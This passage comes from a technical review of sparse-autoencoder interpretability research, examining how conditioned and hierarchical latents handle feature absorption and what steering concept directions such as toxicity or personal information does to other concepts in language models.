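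Free latents can also duplicate the toxicity information in the conditioned latent. The label loss can stay just as low if the conditioned latent's decoder direction shrinks almost to zero and free latents do all the reconstruction. AlignSAE's decorrelation penalty targets this kind of leakage. In other designs, a researcher could check for it by setting the conditioned latent to zero and measuring how much the reconstruction error on toxic text rises. If the error hardly rises, the latent is little more than a linear probe.

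### G-SAE's absorption scores

Härle and colleagues evaluated their autoencoders with SAEBench, a set of eight tests by Karvonen and colleagues. The next table gives two of the results. The absorption test extends Chanin and colleagues' measure to include partial absorption. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most relevant to one class of text and measures whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. A high score means that different concepts use different latents.

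| Conditioned concepts | Absorption, without labels | Absorption, with labels | Perturbation, without labels | Perturbation, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (1) | 0.338 | 0.607 | 0.276 | 0.310 |
| Shakespearean style (1) | 0.425 | 0.416 | 0.194 | 0.251 |
| Personal information (24) | 0.061 | 0.414 | 0.219 | 0.229 |

Härle and colleagues mark higher absorption scores as better and conclude that G-SAE performs about as well as an ordinary autoencoder on the benchmark. But they label the score "mean absorption fraction", and a larger fraction of absorbed cases would be worse, so they may have the direction backwards. If the scores are absorption fractions, conditioning increased absorption from 34% to 61% for the toxicity autoencoder and from 6% to 41% for the personal-information autoencoder.

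The low score of 0.061 also suggests that these scores are raw fractions of cases absorbed, so lower is better. If higher were better, 0.061 would presumably mean that about 94% of cases were absorbed. But this autoencoder has 2,048 active latents, and Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest there should be little absorption at that number. This is not conclusive, because Härle and colleagues trained on small, specialised datasets, and these autoencoders may represent first letters badly for other reasons.

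Even if absorption did increase, the test covers first letters, not toxicity or insults, so it can't show whether a conditioned latent lost part of its concept to another latent. There is no obvious reason for toxicity labels to affect how spelling is represented, and the table gives only one figure for each case, so ruling out chance would require repeated training runs. The scores also don't closely follow the number of concepts. Conditioning one concept raised the absorption score by 0.27 in one case and lowered it slightly in the other, while conditioning 24 raised it by 0.35. The perturbation score rose in all three cases, which is evidence against a general loss of separation.

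### Matryoshka autoencoders

A Matryoshka autoencoder contains nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. In one configuration, the smallest dictionary is the first 96 latents, the next is the first 288, and so on up to all 6,144. If the toxicity latent is among the first 96 and the insult latent is not, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct insults without an insult latent. Keeping the toxicity latent off for insults would then increase that dictionary's reconstruction error.

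However, by the earlier calculation, a dictionary of 96 latents is also prone to hedging. Its own loss can push the toxicity latent to include some of the insult direction, while the loss for the full dictionary pushes it back towards the toxicity direction alone. Matryoshka training may therefore reduce absorption but cause some mixing.

Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse in every design as they widened the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but only slightly in the Matryoshka design. On absorption and one other test, hierarchical autoencoders did 30% to 40% better than the rest, despite somewhat worse reconstruction. But Matryoshka autoencoders often had no advantage above 200 active latents. Härle and colleagues suggest exploring Matryoshka autoencoders to deal with the weak responses between neighbouring concepts, but G-SAE has a budget of 2,048 active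 latents, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit.

### Do the hierarchies mean anything?

Reducing absorption is only useful if the resulting latents form sensible hierarchies, such as toxicity with insult and threat below it. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* for six autoencoder designs trained without labels on image representations. They treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active in at least about 90% of the cases where the other was active, giving more weight to strong activations. They then checked whether parents were more general than their children and whether parent and child activations rose together.

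Ordinary TopK autoencoders already contained reasonable families, covering about a third of their latents. Matryoshka designs reduced the kind of absorption in which the parent is completely off, but a softer kind remained, in which the parent stays on but weakens as the child strengthens. For toxicity, this would mean a latent that responds less to a severe insult than to a mild one. Conditioning should help with this too, since G-SAE's labels push the toxicity latent towards 1 for both insults. Grandien and colleagues' rule for choosing parents excludes most pairs with severe absorption, so their results may understate how common it is.

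The most successful design nests sparsity budgets instead of dictionaries, reconstructing each activation with 64 active latents, then 128, and so on. On CLIP's representations, it placed 3,341 of its 6,144 latents in families, compared with 1,012 for nested dictionaries. However, about 1,700 latents had a sibling so similar that more than half of the images activating either one activated both. Grandien and colleagues consider these latents potentially redundant. Such a design may keep parents active without separating sibling concepts such as insult and threat.

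H-SAE builds a hierarchy into the autoencoder. It has 361 parent latents with 16 children each, and a child can be active only when its parent is. This rules out complete absorption within a family, but Grandien and colleagues found that many children had no coherent meaning and no clear connection to their parents. Conditioning a parent on the label toxicity and its children on insult and threat could make the children meaningful, but combining labels with this hierarchy appears to be untested.

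### Penalties on overlap

Another approach is to discourage latents from overlapping. Matching pursuit does this indirectly, because once it has subtracted one latent's contribution, it is unlikely to choose a similar direction. In Grandien and colleagues' tests on CLIP, it left only 6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. But similar latents were so rarely active together that no family met the 90% rule. Such an autoencoder would have difficulty keeping both a toxicity latent and an insult latent active for the same comment.

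Härle and colleagues suggest adding a loss that reduces correlations between latents. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) tried such a loss in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, using an autoencoder with 256 latents for GPT-2 Medium and no concept labels. The correlations appeared slightly weaker, but a bug affected the measurement, and the researchers treat the result as qualitative.

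When one concept contains another, a penalty on correlated activations would reward absorption. In the invented dataset, the toxicity and insult labels have a correlation of 0.76, so two perfect latents must have the same correlation. If the toxicity latent instead stays off for insults, the correlation falls to $-0.05$. Penalising similar decoder directions is safer, because absorption raises the cosine between the two directions from 0 to 0.71. But if the model itself represents the concepts with a cosine of 0.8, a strong penalty on similar directions would push the decoder directions further apart than the model's own directions for the concepts.

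## What steering one concept does to the others

Steering with a toxicity latent can change more than toxicity, even if the latent classifies every comment correctly, because steering uses the latent's decoder direction rather than the encoder row that detects toxicity. The model's later layers also process the altered activation and may mix concepts that the autoencoder had separated.

### How a push along one direction moves another concept

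Write $\mathbf{u}_T$ and $\mathbf{u}_I$ again for the directions of toxicity and insult, both of length 1, with a cosine of $\rho$. Adding $\alpha$ units of toxicity changes the reading along the insult direction by

$$\mathbf{u}_I\cdot(\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{u}_T)-\mathbf{u}_I\cdot\mathbf{x}=\alpha\rho$$

With a cosine of 0.8, a push of 2 along toxicity moves the insult reading by 1.6. If a researcher steers several concepts at once, with strengths $\alpha_i$, the reading for concept $j$ moves by

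$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_{ij}, \qquad \rho_{jj}=1$$

The number of concepts matters much more for steering than for detection. Suppose someone suppresses 24 concepts equally and every pair has a cosine of 0.2. Each concept's reading then moves by $1 + 23 \times 0.2 = 5.6$ times the intended amount. The reading for an untargeted 25th concept with the same cosines moves by 4.8 times the intended amount. With random directions in 4096 dimensions, the cosines are tiny and have mixed signs, so the 25th reading would typically move by only about 0.08 times the intended amount.

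Side effects may accumulate more slowly in practice. When Cassano and colleagues erased nine objects from their image generator, recognition of everything else was still 60.9%. Erasing a single object kept 90% on average, so nine erasures with independent effects would have left 39%.

A researcher can try to cancel the side effect by steering along $(\mathbf{u}_T-\rho\,\mathbf{u}_I)/(1-\rho^2)$, the vector derived earlier as an encoder row that does not respond to insult. At a cosine of 0.8, this vector is 1.67 times as long as $\mathbf{u}_T$, so it may disturb other concepts more.

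Whether the correction helps depends on how the later layers read insult. If they read it along $\mathbf{u}_I$, the plain push moves insult and the corrected one doesn't. If they instead use a row tilted away from toxicity, as a good insult latent does, the plain push leaves insult unchanged and the corrected one lowers it by 2.2 units for every unit of toxicity. The side effect therefore can't be predicted from the cosine alone, or from the autoencoder's insult latent, whose value may stay constant while the model's text becomes more insulting.

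Label overlap can add to the problem. A common way to get a steering direction without an autoencoder is to take the average activation on texts with the concept and subtract the average on texts without it. In Jigsaw's data, 48% of toxic comments are insults and hardly any non-toxic comments are, so the difference vector for toxicity would be roughly $\mathbf{u}_T + 0.48\,\mathbf{u}_I$. This vector would have a cosine of 0.43 with the insult direction even if the model's toxicity and insult directions were at right angles. As with hedging, conditioning a latent for each concept could avoid this.

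### Steering several concepts with G-SAE

Härle and colleagues steer with the decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the conditioned latents:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{C}\beta_i\,\gamma_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \beta_i=\frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the steered activation. The factor $\beta_i$ scales every direction to the length of the activation, so a strength $\alpha$ of $-0.4$ on one concept subtracts a vector 40% as long as the activation. When several concepts are steered together, $\gamma_i$ depends on how present each concept already is, and equals $f_i$ for weakening concepts and $1-f_i$ for strengthening them. When only one concept is steered, $\gamma_i$ is always 1.

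If the latents match their labels, a word without personal information gets almost no push, and a phone number gets one only along the phone-number direction. Most of the 24 directions therefore add almost nothing to the sum on each token. This helps less with toxicity and insult, because both latents should be close to 1 on a toxic insult. With a cosine of 0.8 between their decoder directions, each reading would then fall by 1.8 times the intended amount. Cross-activation also affects steering, because a phone-number latent that responds to an IP address causes an unwanted push along the phone-number direction.

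The success rate in the next table is the average of two scores, one for how well steering changed the concept and one for language quality, as judged by another language model. The aim was to strengthen Shakespearean style and to weaken toxicity and personal information.

| Steering method | Toxicity | Shakespearean style | Both together | Personal information (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
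| Difference vector | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

G-SAE's rate was 0.98 for one concept (toxicity), 0.82 for two and 0.53 for 24 (personal information). The unsteered model's rate fell in much the same way, so G-SAE's improvement over it did not steadily decline. The improvement was 0.09 for one concept, 0.15 for two and 0.12 for 24.

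The concept scores also measure different things. For toxicity, the score is 1 minus Perspective's toxicity rating. For personal information, it is the percentage reduction in privacy violations relative to the unsteered model, so the unsteered model scores zero. Its overall score of 0.41 must therefore be the average of that zero and a language quality of 0.82. If steering preserved that quality, G-SAE's 0.53 corresponds to about 24% fewer violations, and the difference vector's 0.42 to about 2% fewer. G-SAE's effect on privacy was thus modest, though clearly larger than the difference vector's.

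The settings also changed from task to task. The strength was $-0.4$ for toxicity alone, $-1.0$ for toxicity when combined with style, and $-3.0$ for personal information. Härle and colleagues warn that values below $-1$ or above $1$ may push the model outside its normal range. They also used a different layer for Shakespearean style when they combined it with toxicity.

G-SAE did no better than the difference vector on the pair. But the two concepts are unrelated, so a difference vector for one should pick up little of the other, which leaves less for conditioning to correct. Härle and colleagues attribute G-SAE's results on toxicity to the scaling by presence, but under their own rule, this scaling has no effect when they steer only one concept.

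None of these rates measures what steering did to concepts other than the target. The quality score should fall when the grammar is broken, but a fluent text that had also become more formal or more cheerful could still score well.

### Measuring the effect on every other concept

*From Isolation to Entanglement* measures these side effects. Mueller and colleagues steered with the unlabelled autoencoders from their test of label overlap. For each value of a concept, such as "science", they chose the latent whose activation correlated most strongly with it. They set this latent to five times its highest activation in the training data and decoded the result. They then added back the autoencoder's original reconstruction error, so that only the steering could change the model's behaviour.

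A linear classifier on the model's final layer then measured how the log-odds of every value had changed. Write $S_{ij}$ for the change in value $j$ after steering value $i$. The two scores are

$$\text{selectivity}_i=\frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i=\frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ji}|}$$

where $j$ runs over the values of the other three concepts. A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects together are as large as the intended effect. Independence is low when steering other concepts also moves the concept in question.

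The next table gives the average selectivity for two correlations between science and positive sentiment in the autoencoder's training data.

| Autoencoder | Pythia 70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia 70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma 2 2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma 2 2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

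Steering generally raised the intended value, but it also moved many unrelated ones. The four concepts have 11 values, so steering a sentiment could affect eight values of other concepts. With eight such values, a selectivity of 0.84 means that the average side effect was 15% as large as the intended effect, and 0.29 means 43%. Some individual values had much higher selectivity, up to 1.29. Average independence ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. Selectivity and independence both have sums as denominators, so they would fall as a researcher added concepts, even if each side effect stayed the same size.

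A higher training correlation had no consistent effect. Selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two, while independence fell in four and rose in two. Substantial side effects appeared even at a correlation of 0.1, so label overlap can't be their main cause. But only one pair of values was correlated, and an effect confined to that pair could disappear in an average over all the values. At a correlation of 1.0, Mueller and colleagues saw outputs in which several concepts had changed. For instance, when they steered Pythia towards positive sentiment, it wrote about a material in an air-conditioning system.

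They had expected better selectivity because the same autoencoders scored well on DCI disentanglement. They may have steered the wrong latents. They cite a 2025 finding by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov that the latents that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. They therefore repeated the test with latents chosen by gradient, which estimates how much each latent contributes to the classifier's result. The effects grew, but selectivity and independence fell slightly, so choosing better latents did not solve the problem.

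Mueller and colleagues also distinguish selective latents from latents that merely don't interact. Suppose steering science raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 0.5, and steering positive sentiment raises them by 2. If steering both raises them by 2.5, the latents don't interact, but the science latent still isn't selective because it changes sentiment. In their experiments, the sum of the separate effects predicted the combined effect with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 at both correlations.

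If the same held for 24 conditioned latents, a researcher could measure each latent's side effects once and add them up instead of testing all 276 pairs.

The additive result is less informative for the sparse shift autoencoders, because they work on the final layer, where the classifier also takes its input. Both the decoder and the classifier's log-odds are linear, so the effects have to add up. The other autoencoders were in the middle of the model, where this wasn't guaranteed. The low selectivity of the sparse shift autoencoders must come from the directions themselves, because no later layers could have mixed the concepts.

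Steering at five times the highest training value is extreme, though, and the classifier's training data contained no activations that large, so some of the measured side effects may come from the strength of the steering. The latents were also unconditioned, and most concepts were spread over about ten of them. Nobody appears to have published the same matrix of effects for conditioned latents.

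### Swapping one fact for another

AlignSAE's swap test comes closest to a causal test of conditioned latents. In this test, Yang and colleagues add another slot's direction to make GPT-2 give a different fact about the same person.

The paper's abstract reports 94.8% success with six concepts, but the detailed results support a lower figure. The best strength at layer 6 gives 84.7%, and the error analysis lists 154 failures in 1,000 swaps at that strength. Success rose from 54% at a strength of 1 to 85% at 2, then fell to 23% at 10.

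Yang and colleagues also checked whether the failed answers were at least the right kind of fact:

| Steered towards | Failures at strength 2 | Right kind of answer | Failures at strength 10 | Right kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth city | 56 | 64% | 141 | 65% |
| Birth date | 20 | 100% | 139 | 100% |
| Employer | 9 | 89% | 137 | 98% |
| Major | 1 | 100% | 128 | 60% |
| University | 52 | 81% | 102 | 99% |
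| Work city | 16 | 56% | 119 | 79% |
| All | 154 | 75% | 766 | 83% |

In one case at strength 10, the model answered "Geography" when the person's major was physical therapy. Strong steering can thus produce the right kind of answer while impairing the model's recall of the fact. The table provides little evidence about interference between related concepts, because a person's work city would presumably count as the right kind of answer when the target was their birth city.

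With 20 relations, the best steering success rate was only 7.86%, compared with at most 2.7% for an ordinary autoencoder. Detection was still perfect, with the correct slot the most active at every step. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor steering to the two-step questions, because the second answer depends on information that the model gathers from many earlier tokens, and they changed the activation at only one token in one layer. Since the task changed along with the number of relations, the drop from 84.7% doesn't show that 20 concepts are harder to steer than six. They tested detection but not steering with 91 relations.

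They also looked for side effects in free text. A language model rated fluency at 2.0 out of 5 without steering and 2.1 with it, based on only five and 15 texts respectively. In the examples, steering changed the opening words and little else. One text steered towards "major" began with "French" and went on to give someone's date of birth. The ratings show no loss of fluency, but they don't measure steering's effect on the other five concepts.

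### A reference for precise control

It is easier to judge how much control is achievable when the relevant concepts are known. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model relies on three attributes here: the correct name (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

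They built a supervised dictionary with one direction for every value of each attribute. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, they subtract the old direction and add the new one:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{edited}}=\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mike}}$$

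They then compare the model's next word after the edit with its next word when they insert the activation from a real sentence about Mike. This is a stricter test than checking for the intended answer, because the edit has to reproduce the effect of a real change in that one attribute. Linear classifiers also generally detected the new value for the edited attribute and the old values for the other two. In this setting, a supervised dictionary could change one attribute without changing the others.

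Makelov and colleagues next tried the same edits with ordinary autoencoders, usually removing one latent and adding another. An autoencoder with one latent for every combination of names and order could succeed trivially, since swapping that latent would replace the whole activation. They therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. TopK and gated autoencoders (which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly) were competitive with the supervised dictionary when trained on these sentences. The older design with a sparsity penalty was markedly worse, and worse still when trained on general web text. Changing more of its latents helped only slightly.

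Several differences could explain why control worked better here than in Mueller and colleagues' experiments. GPT-2 uses these three attributes to choose the next word, and the edits targeted the groups of attention heads that carry them. The edits also replaced an old value with a new one at its usual size. Mueller and colleagues instead set a latent to five times its maximum, and AlignSAE's swaps add the new slot's direction without subtracting the old slot's.

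The averaging method would not work unchanged for related concepts. The average activation of toxic comments includes much of the insult direction, for the same reason that a difference vector does. A supervised reference for toxicity and insult would have to estimate both directions together, for example by regressing the activations on both labels.
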